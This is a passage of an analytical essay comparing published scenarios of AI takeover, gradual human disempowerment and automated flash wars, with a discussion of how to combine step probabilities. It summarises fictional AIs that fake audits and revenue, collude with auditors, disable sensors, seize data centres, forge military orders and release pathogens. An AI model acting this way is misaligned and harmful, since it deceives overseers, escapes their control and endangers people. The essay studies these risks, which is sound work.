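The automated firms' share of all output is then about 14 per cent after 10 years, 32 per cent after 20 and 59 per cent after 30, passing half in the 27th year. Boards have only bought software that paid for itself, and nobody has decided on a handover. The other firms have more than doubled their output by then, so most of their owners would hardly feel they had lost anything.

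If the automated firms grow by only 6 per cent a year, they need about a century to pass half, which would give several generations of voters time to object. So the reviewer's complaint about efficiency matters a good deal, even if competition eventually pushes in the direction Critch describes.

Automated firms could also produce half of output without holding half of the power. People could own all of them and decide what to do with the proceeds, as long as the firms did what their owners wanted.

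### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano pressed this point in the comments under the post. He argued that a company whose AI served its owners would also automate completely, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, and he asked when it would start using its resources against its shareholders. In the story, the machines still get their factories and electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. Christiano argued that an aligned AI would put the same effort into keeping its owners alive, and that the company's automated chief executive would warn the board long before supplies ran out. He concluded that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned, since they could do much better for their owners, know it, and don't care.

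He also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if someone reinvests 95 per cent of their income while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent, their share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Even with half their original share, they could easily afford food, because the economy would be so much larger.

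Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that the trouble starts with a failure to bargain. In his story, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach an agreement, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle. He also warned against treating a number close to 1 as 1. An AI that gets 9,999 out of 10,000 decisions right will still get about a hundred wrong in a million.

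Christiano was not persuaded, and considered an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want a textbook case of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the two men might disagree about how hard such a system is to correct. If a small team can correct it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition stops the team from fixing it, but if correcting it takes nearly as much work as the original training, the AI is the main problem.

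Critch's reply explains well why directors would accept less and less control, but it is weaker on how companies that started out slightly misaligned would use up the oxygen. That could happen only if their AI no longer obeyed any of its owners' instructions, so the extinction ending seems to require serious misalignment as well as competition. The handover requires less, because Christiano accepts that even well-aligned companies would automate everything. In his version, though, shareholders could still ask for their money and get it, so they would have delegated production on a vast scale but kept the final say.

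Harm could also come from a goal that the owners chose themselves. A third commenter pointed out that a high share price isn't always good for shareholders, since a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where they live. A faithful AI told to maximise the share price might do this more efficiently than any human manager. Laws exist to prevent this, but they would be weaker if countries competed to attract automated companies.

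### Christiano's own story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published "Another (outer) alignment failure story". In an outer alignment failure, AI systems learn to pursue what their training rewards, but the training rewards the wrong thing. Christiano confirmed in a comment that all the machines in this story are misaligned, so his diagnosis differs from Critch's even though the two worlds look alike.

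AI systems first take over factories, shipping, construction and investment, and they design drones for the armed forces. Soon people can't judge a factory design or a battle plan on its merits, so they judge by results, such as whether their savings grow and whether the cities survive in war games. Some results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city if they can doctor the messages coming out of it.

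Engineers fix each failure with penalties, more auditors and more cameras. These fixes work for years, but machines come to build the cameras and run the audits too, and they have learned to make sure nobody reports a problem. In the end, the machines seize the data centres, disable the sensors and replace the records with ones that always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

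China comes into this story at two points. During the early boom, the American defence establishment no longer knows what a war would look like. Its top priority becomes keeping the boom as fast at home as in China, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant. Later, many people are frightened and still understand enough to shut the new factories down. But a country that did this alone would be resigning itself to military irrelevance, and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen if China kept going.

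Rivalry speeds up the handover here and then makes it harder to reverse, without any fighting. It may matter most while people can still stop. There are even treaties, which seem to work because nobody is dying. Christiano said in the comments that he had mostly extrapolated from the recent absence of major war, and that one might still break out before things sped up.

They might not have stopped even without China. New homes are going up everywhere, most people are healthier and happier by every measure they have, and those who are afraid can't point to visible damage. A government that proposed closing the factories would struggle to win an election.

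Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He thought alignment would probably be easier than in the story, society less competent and the outcome better, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He guessed that the world would take 3 to 30 years to go from slightly strange to beyond human understanding. The story is set near the fast end of that range, and he named competition between the United States and China as one factor in the speed.

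### From firms to governments

In Critch's stories, governments fail to control the companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, like companies, could gradually stop serving people's interests because neither would still need people.

The production-web stories start from the economy. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. The economy mostly makes things people want because people do the work and spend the wages. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and people lose much of their influence over what the economy makes.

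States also need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in crediting this need with much of the growth of representative government. Even a dictator needs security staff, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and kept order with AI police would have less to fear from its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that rely on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison gives some support for the mechanism but not for its most extreme results, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one.

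No AI in this account needs to seek power, and each system may do what it was told. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food in a booming economy. In the relative case, life could be very comfortable, with less crime and better public services, which would make it hard for people to organise against their loss of influence.

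Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, for example, citizens who once funded the government would live on its payments. They would depend on its goodwill just when it depended less on theirs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

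People may resist more than these stories allow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against a technology or redirected it in industrial history. He adds that people act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour starts a bank run, so the mere prospect of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

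This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and protest and give reasons why each would lose force, but it is a good criticism of the timing. In Critch's version with adapting banks, people ask for a shutdown only when it would already mean civil war. Workers who lost their jobs twenty years earlier would presumably have protested then, when they could still have won. But unrest would not necessarily slow the handover. A frightened government might respond by automating its police, one of the steps that Kulveit and colleagues worry about most.

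### When the competitors are armies

Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the reasons for governments to adopt AI, along with efficiency and tighter control of their own officials. A country that relies on people for its defence may be outmatched by its rivals. Critch described a similar route in his exchange with Christiano. Two cultures want to preserve human values, but a group within the first cares more about efficiency. The group's companies are slightly faster, and the advantage adds up until the first culture starts to threaten the second. By then the first culture's leaders can no longer rein the group in, and the second culture automates to keep up.

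The control loop still works with a navy instead of a furniture maker, but the navy gets less feedback. Customers test a company's products every day, whereas a navy may go decades without a battle. Admirals have to rely on war games, intelligence and guesses about the other side, so they can automate in response to a Chinese programme that doesn't exist. In Christiano's story, a country's forecasts of what would happen if it stopped come from the AI systems it would be switching off.

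The furniture maker loses customers gradually if it falls behind and can change its mind after a bad year, whereas a navy that falls behind may be defeated in an afternoon. Governments therefore have reason to automate earlier than the evidence strictly justifies, especially during a crisis.

But there are far fewer armies than companies. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Critch's post, argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output, and China more than $14 trillion. Their leaders would be trying to save their own lives, a stronger motive than most treaties have behind them, and honest AI advisers would tell them about the danger. Shulman still thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous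 risks, though he considered it unlikely. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 he gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. He put the chance of a single AI power taking over the world at about 3 per cent.

The powers in Shulman's scenario would also need to check on one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. They told the two apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. No such measurement exists for AI. A missile battery that waits for an officer's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight.

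Military automation is also an answer to Christiano's question about where the harm comes in. If a government automates its forces only to keep up with a rival, and every weapon obeys it perfectly, it has still removed the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. The government then has less reason to keep acting in its people's interests, even though the AI is aligned with the government.

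## What happens in the stories where fighting breaks out?

In several published stories, governments automate their armed forces to keep up with a rival and then use them in a war that usually kills most of humanity. Few of these wars leave an AI in charge. In most of them, the machines have no goals of their own and do what people set them up to do, very fast and sometimes on false information.

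### How a flash war works

In a flash war, fighting starts or spreads because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. In a very short example from the second half of Critch's 2021 post, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One of the systems malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

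Critch then retells the story with people in the loop. Each country appoints officers to read the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate with everything if it reports an attack. This time the malfunction misinforms the officers instead of firing the missiles, and everyone still dies. Critch attributes both outcomes to the same process, in which countries deter major threats with major threats, distrust each other deeply, and have no way to de-escalate. Better sensors would make the accident rarer but wouldn't remove the threats.

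How much the officers help depends on how often they would disobey. If each country's system had a 1 per cent chance every year of reporting an attack that wasn't happening, the chance of at least one false report from the two systems over thirty years would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If machines retaliated, that would also be the chance of war. If officers dismissed nine false reports in ten, the chance of war would fall to about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Petrov did dismiss a false warning in 1983, so the assumption in Critch's second version that the officers always obey seems too pessimistic.

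Another published version starts years before the false alarm. Commanders ask AI systems for plans, find them better than their own, and give the systems more influence. International tension is rising, and a new weapon makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect. The commanders fear losing a war before they can respond, so they let the AI control retaliation. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust the others to hold back. Then one system reports an attack that hasn't happened and fires back at once, and the war is over before anyone understands how it started.

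The fighting begins when a sensor picks something up and software classifies it as an attack. An automated response follows within seconds. The other side's sensors detect this response, which is a real attack even if the first one wasn't, and its systems fire back. From then on, finding the original fault would not stop the war, because both sides are detecting real missiles. The exchange continues without anyone having had time to review it.

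*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this feedback loop to flash crashes caused by trading algorithms. In the crash of 2010, automated traders reacting to one another helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but deaths in a war would be permanent. A stock exchange can also halt trading for everyone at once, while nobody has the authority to halt two hostile armed forces.

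Such a loop grows only if each response is larger than the attack that provoked it. If each is *k* times as large, the *n*th response is *k*ⁿ times as large as the original provocation. If a response takes five seconds, there are twelve in a minute. With *k* = 1.5, the twelfth is about 130 times as large as the provocation, but with *k* = 0.8 it is about 7 per cent as large and the clash dies out. So a flash war needs systems that are fast and that overreact. Speed matters because it leaves people no time to correct the overreaction. If every response had to wait for a ten-minute discussion, the same twelve would take two hours, which is long enough for a president to phone his counterpart.

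For this to happen, AI systems need only permission to fire and weapons that can kill millions. They don't have to be smarter than people or have plans of their own. Once they run out of weapons, they can do nothing more, and any survivors could switch them off. So although the deaths can't be reversed, the systems' authority may still be revocable in the sense used for the fleet off Taiwan.

### Red lines in software

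Critch later developed the idea with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies stories in which all or almost all humans die according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. In its story about states, robots take over much of mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries trade less and have less to lose from a war. They replace soldiers with drones, eventually in fleets of tens of millions. People command the drones remotely at first, then leave command almost entirely to AI.

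Political leaders write red lines into the drones' software, and during negotiations they sometimes tighten these limits to look tough. The automated counterattacks are excessive, so a small violation provokes a response that crosses a more serious line, and the fighting escalates. Reversing the process is difficult in practice and makes leaders look weak to their own voters. The drones can go on fighting even as the people they defend die out, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

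A threat is more convincing if the leader who makes it can't easily take it back, so the leaders' motive is believable. But a leader who wants to deter an enemy also has a reason to announce their red lines, and an enemy who knows where they are can avoid crossing them. The story is more plausible if the red lines are secret, or if leaders change them so often that the other side loses track. The automated mines and factories matter too, because drones that needed human workers to make their parts would not outlast those workers by much.

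Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story in which robotics companies fight governments. By 2029, privately owned robots can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. Parliaments can't agree on how to regulate the companies, and employees grow more loyal to the companies than to their countries. Then drones from an authoritarian state spy on one company's site. The company destroys the drones and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad.

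A company's own government sends in the police. The company's executives fear for their lives and secretly launch a cyberattack on the government, which traces the attack and responds with military force. Similar fights break out in other countries. One company releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its employees, hoping to trade it for their safety. The negotiations fail and most people die.

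An incident arising from foreign rivalry starts this war, but the main conflict is domestic. AI is a tool throughout, since executives and officials choose each step. Critch and Tsimerman class both stories as intentional because somebody means to kill some people, even if nobody means to kill almost everyone.

### Ninety-three minutes in 2032

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* is a short film about a crisis over Taiwan, with a written backstory that times some events to the second. In the story, both the United States and China have put AI into the systems that command their forces, including nuclear forces, by 2032. They do this to give commanders better intelligence and more time to decide (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Artificial Escalation*, 2023).

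The American system, called TLDR, advises commanders. Its makers trained it in simulations until its advice closely matched that of human experts, and it has since done well in several incidents near Taiwan. China has a similar system. In the backstory, the crisis on 26 October 2032 goes as follows, with times in US Mountain Time.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 a.m. | A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace, and Taiwan then shoots it down | Taiwanese commanders, from options that TLDR offers |
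| 2:26 | A Chinese AI cyberweapon gets into Taiwan's network and from there into American nuclear command | Chinese commanders order the attack, but the cyberweapon finds its own way into nuclear command |
| 2:28 | American missile defences go on higher alert, and China starts to move its mobile missiles | The AI systems alone |
| 2:32–2:41 | American forces go to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of readiness, and Chinese underwater drones close in on American submarines | People, who accept the systems' recommendations |
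| 2:43 | One of these drones destroys itself beside the USS *Nebraska*, which sinks with all hands | The drone alone |
| 2:50–3:15 | The United States chooses a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads | The President |
| About 3:30 | Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles at the mainland | Taiwanese commanders, following an existing plan |
| 3:51 | China launches 376 nuclear warheads | The Chinese government |
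| 3:55 | The United States launches 699 | The American government |

Several hundred million people die in the first week. Soot then blocks out the sun, food production falls to 27 per cent of its pre-war level, and nearly 8 billion people are left to starve. That is a very high toll even for a nuclear winter. On its page about the film, the Future of Life Institute estimates that a nuclear winter could kill two people in three.

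The part of this story closest to a pure flash war lasts 24 seconds, from 2:28:13 to 2:28:37. TLDR is allowed to raise alert levels without asking anyone, since a higher alert isn't an attack. But the Chinese system has learned from its experts to expect the United States to ready its missile defences early in a first strike, so it treats the alert as a sign that one is coming. The actual American plan is to ready them late, to avoid alarming China. Both sides' systems then react to each other's preparations before any missile has been launched.

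After that, people have more than an hour, and they approve most of the important steps. At DEFCON 2 they treat the machine's recommendation almost as an order. The Future of Life Institute argues that commanders with only a moment to think are more likely to trust a computer. But the President's advisers debate for about 25 minutes and still choose to sabotage China's nuclear weapons, which helps convince Beijing that a first strike has begun. Officers on both sides try to reach each other and fail, because nobody set up reliable channels before the crisis.

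Human policies are much of the reason a nuclear war starts. The United States has given Taiwan missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and hasn't allowed inspections to show which kind they carry. China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and two years before the crisis it adopted a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack. Without these policies, the 34 cruise missiles would have been much less likely to start a nuclear war, however badly the AI systems performed.

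AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI systems will not have the role that films and studies give them, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political and military decision. It cites a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. This is a good objection to the version of Critch's story in which a machine fires the missiles. It is weaker against *Artificial Escalation*, where both governments could fully keep that agreement. No AI launches a nuclear weapon in that story, but an AI sinks a nuclear-armed submarine, and the President then has to make a political decision he would not otherwise have faced.

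### An AI that starts a war on purpose

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a misaligned AI called U3 deliberately manoeuvres the United States and China into war. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect AI to advance so quickly or be so hard to control.

OpenEye, the American company that builds U3, lets U3 run almost all its research and check its security. By March 2026 U3 controls OpenEye's data centres, and copies of it spread to Israel, China and Russia. U3 doesn't wait for the American or Chinese armed forces to put it in command, because rival AI systems are growing stronger. It secretly develops biological weapons. Soldiers in submarines and shelters could survive those and fight back, so U3 wants the great powers to use up their weapons on each other first.

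U3 plants a message in Beijing that leads an aide to write a memo about invading Taiwan in three months, and a CIA informant takes the memo. It also gives Chinese leaders false evidence that the United States plans to strike their AI supply chain. The leaders believe it because American forces really are building up in the Pacific. Then U3 calls an American ship near Taiwan, imitates a commander's voice, gives the correct authentication codes and orders a strike on a Chinese base.

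The President is astonished, but he won't admit a mistake to voters, and he thinks that China is about to invade anyway. Congress authorises force. Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials are too suspicious of how the fighting started. It releases its pathogens, and by January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity is alive. U3 rules the survivors and eventually houses them under glass domes. (The dates of the war clash. U3 forges the order in July 2026, but the pandemic begins in June, two weeks into the war.)

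This story ends in AI rule, and the AI, U3, deliberately provokes the war that comes before it. U3 uses the war to weaken the people who could stop the takeover. Nobody gives it authority because of the fighting, so the war isn't quite the pretext that the generals fear in AI 2027. U3 expects to win without a war and provokes one only to improve its odds, so even within the story the war makes a takeover only somewhat more likely. Rivalry probably matters more earlier on, when OpenEye, with American competitors four months behind and a Chinese one seven months behind, doesn't want to stop and examine U3 properly.

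An AI that has already broken into military communications could plausibly forge the order. The President's response is less plausible. The officer who approved the strike could say whose voice he had heard, and the real commander would deny having given the order. A president who wanted to avoid a war would then have a good, truthful excuse to offer Beijing. The story works only if the President prefers to fight, so Clymer has U3 persuade the CIA beforehand that an invasion is certain.

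### The blockade of 2034

In *A 2032 takeoff story*, whose author had worked on AI 2027, fighting leads a government to hand its industry and defence to an AI that obeys it. Late in 2033 the United States and China agree to keep humans in the loop in military AI. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other has too. By 2034 China is ahead, partly because robots have helped it build chip factories. A Chinese AI company pays $500 for computing power that costs an American company $2,500.

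The United States starts to sabotage Chinese AI companies more openly. China discovers this, blockades Taiwan and uses its own spies to strike back. The blockade cuts the flow of new AI chips to the United States by 40 per cent, even though much of the production has already moved there. In 2035 the Americans smuggle drones and military robots into China and attack data centres, but they can't stop China from completing a superintelligence in June.

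Chinese leaders fear the conflict will get worse, so they give the superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots. Computing power and the numbers of robots and drones then double every month. By the time the United States threatens missile strikes, China has built air defences that can stop even intercontinental missiles, and the Americans surrender. The author's summary calls this a robot war that China wins, but in the full text the surrender comes before any large battle.

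The conflict is a direct reason for the handover, because China's leaders want to harden the country quickly. They still choose China's future, and the superintelligence brings them a plan based on their values. It is less clear whether they could take back the billion robots, because the story assumes that the AI's goals will continue to match theirs. They rule with the help of an AI that now controls the world, and they depend on its training having been as good as their researchers thought.

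The other branch of *A 2032 takeoff story* contains no war. In that branch, the United States wins the race within months and loses control of its AI, while people remain in charge in the branch with the fighting. The author attributes this difference to the speed of takeoff, because a slow one gives China time to build robots and researchers time to work on alignment. The story therefore doesn't show that a war protects human control. The author also wrote the whole scenario in three days and considers the endings weak.

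*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises the scenario for putting the blockade as late as 2034 and making it a response to American cyberattacks, since a war over Taiwan could easily come earlier and have little to do with AI. In *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a world war that AI doesn't trigger takes the place of the AI story. The post considers a victory for Russia, China and Iran that would leave Taiwan under Chinese control.

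### Conflict without AI rule, and AI rule without a war

A conflict can also lead governments to tighten their control of AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download, and uncensored versions soon circulate online. Professional hacker groups and lone attackers use them against companies and local governments, and the great powers often tolerate the attacks when the victims are in rival countries. In 2028 attackers break into thousands of American servers, and the United States shuts down infected infrastructure at a cost of billions of dollars.

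Relations between the powers get worse, but nobody goes to war. The United States, the European Union and China all ban companies from openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before the attacks, in 2026 and 2027, policymakers in this scenario had decided that AI wouldn't give them a decisive military advantage, so they have less to lose by restricting it than the Chinese leaders of 2035, who expect their superintelligence to save them.

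Critch's fastest story reaches AI rule without a war. A company launches a digital currency and releases free software for automated businesses that bargain and trade in it. Within five months these businesses have deals with almost every major company in the world. They give people houses, food and sometimes yachts, and they run news sites where they select stories that make the new economy look good. Early in the second year, one of the businesses arranges for every country with nuclear weapons to give them up. Armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to agree, and the public celebrates the disarmament.

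Three of the businesses then start to cover the Earth with factories. They divide the planet between them to avoid fighting one another, and people eventually run out of food, water and air, as in the slower production-web stories. The weapons build-up in AI 2027 also ends in a treaty that suits the machines. The great powers lose many of the weapons they could have used to resist both in Clymer's story, where U3 wants a war, and in Critch's, where the automated businesses want peace.

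## Which steps do the stories share, and how should their odds be combined?

Some of the stories contain a war and others don't, but most of them draw on the same six steps. Few need all six.

1. *Capability*: AI becomes good enough that companies and governments gain by delegating important work to it.
2. *Confrontation*: rival states confront each other over AI, and their leaders think war is possible.
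3. *Pressing on*: leaders keep building and using the systems after somebody has warned them of the danger.
4. *Transfer*: civil and military authority passes to AI.
5. *Misalignment*: the systems' goals differ from those their makers intended.
6. *Lock-in*: people cannot take the authority back, and AIs on opposing sides do not check each other.

The steps can happen in a different order. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned before the committee votes to keep using it, and OpenBrain's managers are taking an AI's advice months before the vote. Strictly, a handover needs only capability, transfer and lock-in. The confrontation and the decision to press on help explain why people would let it happen, and misalignment is usually why it ends badly.

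In the table below, "argued for" means that the story gives a reason, good or bad, why the step would happen. "Assumed" means that the step happens without a stated reason, and "not needed" means that the story could reach much the same ending without it. Some of the marks are debatable.

| Story | Capability | Confrontation | Pressing on | Transfer | Misalignment | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
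| Race ending (Agent-5) | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for, but the AIs' secret pact is largely assumed |
| Production web | Assumed | Not needed | Argued for | Argued for, mainly in business | Assumed | Argued for |
| Christiano's story | Assumed | Not needed | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for |
| Clymer's U3 | Assumed | Not needed | Argued for | Argued for, inside one company | Assumed | Argued for |
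| Blockade of 2034 | Assumed | Argued for | Not needed | Argued for | Not needed | Assumed |
| *Artificial Escalation* | Assumed | Argued for | Not needed | Argued for, mostly as advice | Not needed | Not needed |
| Critch's flash war | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed | Assumed in one version, not needed in the other | Not needed | Not needed |

### What the stories can do without

The production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* doesn't need a confrontation, because competition between companies in a single peaceful country is enough to drive it. Evidence that a conflict over Taiwan is less likely should therefore reassure someone who worries about Agent-5 more than someone who worries about the production web. Christiano's story includes rivalry with China but no standoff, and U3 expects to win even if the war it tries to provoke never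 starts.

Every story requires AI to become capable enough for the handover, and most simply assume that it will. Critch's version, for example, begins with researchers publishing an exciting new algorithm "someday". Kokotajlo and his co-authors do much more to defend this step, with separate forecasts of when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve afterwards. Someone who doubts the step has a reason to doubt all seven stories, including those that seem to have nothing else in common.

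The stories in the last two rows of the table end in mass death without AI rule, so they cannot count as support for a handover, even if they are more likely than the others. They look easier to believe because they need neither misalignment nor lock-in. The 2034 blockade does end in a handover, but to an AI that does what China's leaders want.

Leaving out a step usually means asking more of another. A comparison of seven takeover stories, published in 2021, found that three things were enough to tell them apart: how suddenly AI improves, whether one system takes over or many do, and what the systems want. The seven include the production web and three stories by Christiano. Confrontation between states was not one of the three things, though competitive pressure appeared on a longer list. (The comparison also counted an outcome as a takeover only if the AI's goals were bad by human standards,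 so the 2034 blockade would not have qualified.)

A follow-up examined what each story has to assume. If AI leaps ahead within weeks, the story needs an extremely capable system but little explanation of society's response, because nobody has time to respond. In a slow story the AI can be weaker, since people have already given it factories and money, but the writer has to explain why they kept going for years after visible accidents. The production web is the most extreme slow story, and it needs stronger commercial pressure than Christiano's story because its companies make less effort to fix what goes wrong. So a story with no confrontation requires assumptions that are harder to justify at the pressing on and transfer steps, and having fewer steps doesn't automatically make it more likely.

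In one of Christiano's three stories, conflict matters only at lock-in. Misaligned systems spread through the economy and behave well because they would otherwise be shut down. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures put other systems in situations they weren't trained for, and people can no longer remove the influential AIs. Leaders don't delegate power to AI out of fear in this story. War matters because it weakens the people who might have resisted, so a less capable AI can succeed.

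### Multiplying the steps

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the next step given the first, and so on:

P(all six) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × … × P(step 6, given 1 to 5)

If each of these six numbers is 0.7, their product is about 0.12, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.53. Two people who both think every step is more likely than not, and who differ by only 20 percentage points on each, can therefore differ by about 40 points on the whole story. I chose these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, and they aren't estimates for any of the stories.

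AI researchers have argued in steps like this before. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises leading from the creation of powerful AI agents to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith meant the analysis to cover one system or many, and fast or slow takeoffs, as long as misaligned systems end up seeking power and this leads to catastrophe. This breadth is useful because assuming one takeoff speed would lower the argument's probability before the more important steps were considered.

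The number of steps depends partly on who is counting, and it affects people's answers more than it should. Suppose someone gives each of a story's six steps a probability of 0.7, then splits each step in two. Each half should get about 0.84, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. If he instead gives all twelve halves 0.7 because it feels like a modest number, his estimate for the same story drops from 12 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

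How a step is defined matters just as much. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model how a smaller war could lead great powers to fight each other. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this escalates, and the chance that diplomacy fails to stop it. To gauge how often great powers join in, they cite studies of how often allies act on their commitments. In those studies, allies acted on 23 to 30 per cent of all treaty obligations but about 75 per cent of specific military commitments, so the choice between the two measures changes the final product by a factor of about three. Similarly, "confrontation" in the list above could mean a trade embargo, warships around Taiwan or an exchange of fire, and each needs its own estimate.

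### Do such products mislead?

A well-known objection to this method is that it commits what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people who avoid assigning high probabilities to single stages can make anything look nearly impossible. Its example is Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination, which a prediction market put at about 75 per cent in late March 2016. That is consistent with an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, those two numbers might have sounded overconfident.

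*The multiple stage fallacy* adds that forecasters often multiply the wrong numbers. They should estimate each stage's probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened, but even people who know this find it hard to adjust far enough. In this account, the forecaster Nate Silver probably estimated Trump's chances at the later stages without considering what success at the earlier ones would imply.

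An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose governments are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of the six steps has a 0.9 chance if they are careless and a 0.5 chance if they are careful. Anyone who doesn't know which they are should give each step on its own a 0.7 chance, and multiplying those gives 12 per cent again. But the true chance of all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27 per cent. Once five steps have happened, the governments are almost certainly careless, and the sixth step has an 88 per cent chance.

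The objection is right that links between steps can more than double the answer, but they can also reduce it. Even in AI 2027, where we would expect the danger to be emphasised, China's theft of Agent-2 first leads the White House to supervise OpenBrain more closely. People also have more reason to stop if a system is obviously misaligned, so misalignment can make them less likely to press on. If earlier steps lower the chance of just one step from 70 to 40 per cent, the chance of all six falls from 12 to about 7 per cent. If we know only that each step has a 70 per cent chance on its own, the chance of all six could be anything from zero to 70 per cent.

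Which kind of link is stronger depends on how governments and AI systems behave, and can't be settled by arithmetic. Carelessness probably counts for more in a story that unfolds in secret, as Agent-4's does until October, because few people see the warnings that would make them careful. After a public accident, caution could easily count for more.

Multiplying the odds also misleads when one of the steps isn't required. Suppose the five steps other than confrontation each have a 0.7 chance, with or without a confrontation. Their product is about 17 per cent. Including confrontation at 0.7 lowers it to about 12 per cent, but the missing 5 points are handovers that happen in peacetime. The lower figure is the chance of a handover and a confrontation together, so using it as the chance of any handover leaves out nearly a third of the cases.

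High probabilities can also be correct when many people could take the same step. If ten companies each have a 30 per cent chance of automating their management, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 97 per cent. Critch's claim that the production web doesn't depend on who does what is in effect an argument for such high probabilities. The argument is weaker because companies watch each other, so a scandal at one could deter all ten. A production web also requires more than one automated company.

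Some people who dislike multiplying steps instead list the ways something could happen, but someone who wants a high answer can keep adding routes, just as someone who wants a low one can keep adding steps. Six independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 47 per cent chance that at least one happens, and few readers would dispute any single 10 per cent estimate. If the right figure for each were 2 per cent, the total would be 11 per cent.

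Several routes seem worth taking seriously. A survey published in 2021 asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways. On average they gave about 49 per cent to three takeover stories combined, 26 per cent to war and misuse, and 25 per cent to something else. The survey predates ChatGPT, and these figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. But researchers who spread their guesses this widely would presumably not accept the odds of any one story as the odds of losing control.

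The formula is a theorem, so a wrong answer must come from a wrong probability or from treating an optional step as required. Both errors are easier to find when the steps are written down. Someone who gives Agent-5's story a 40 per cent chance, for example, must believe that its six steps have an average probability of about 0.86, each given the ones before, and can then say which steps seem least likely.

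### What a crisis adds

How much a crisis contributes depends on how likely it is, as well as on its counterfactual effect. Suppose a US–China crisis has a probability of 0.2, and a handover has a probability of 0.5 if the crisis happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The total chance of a handover is

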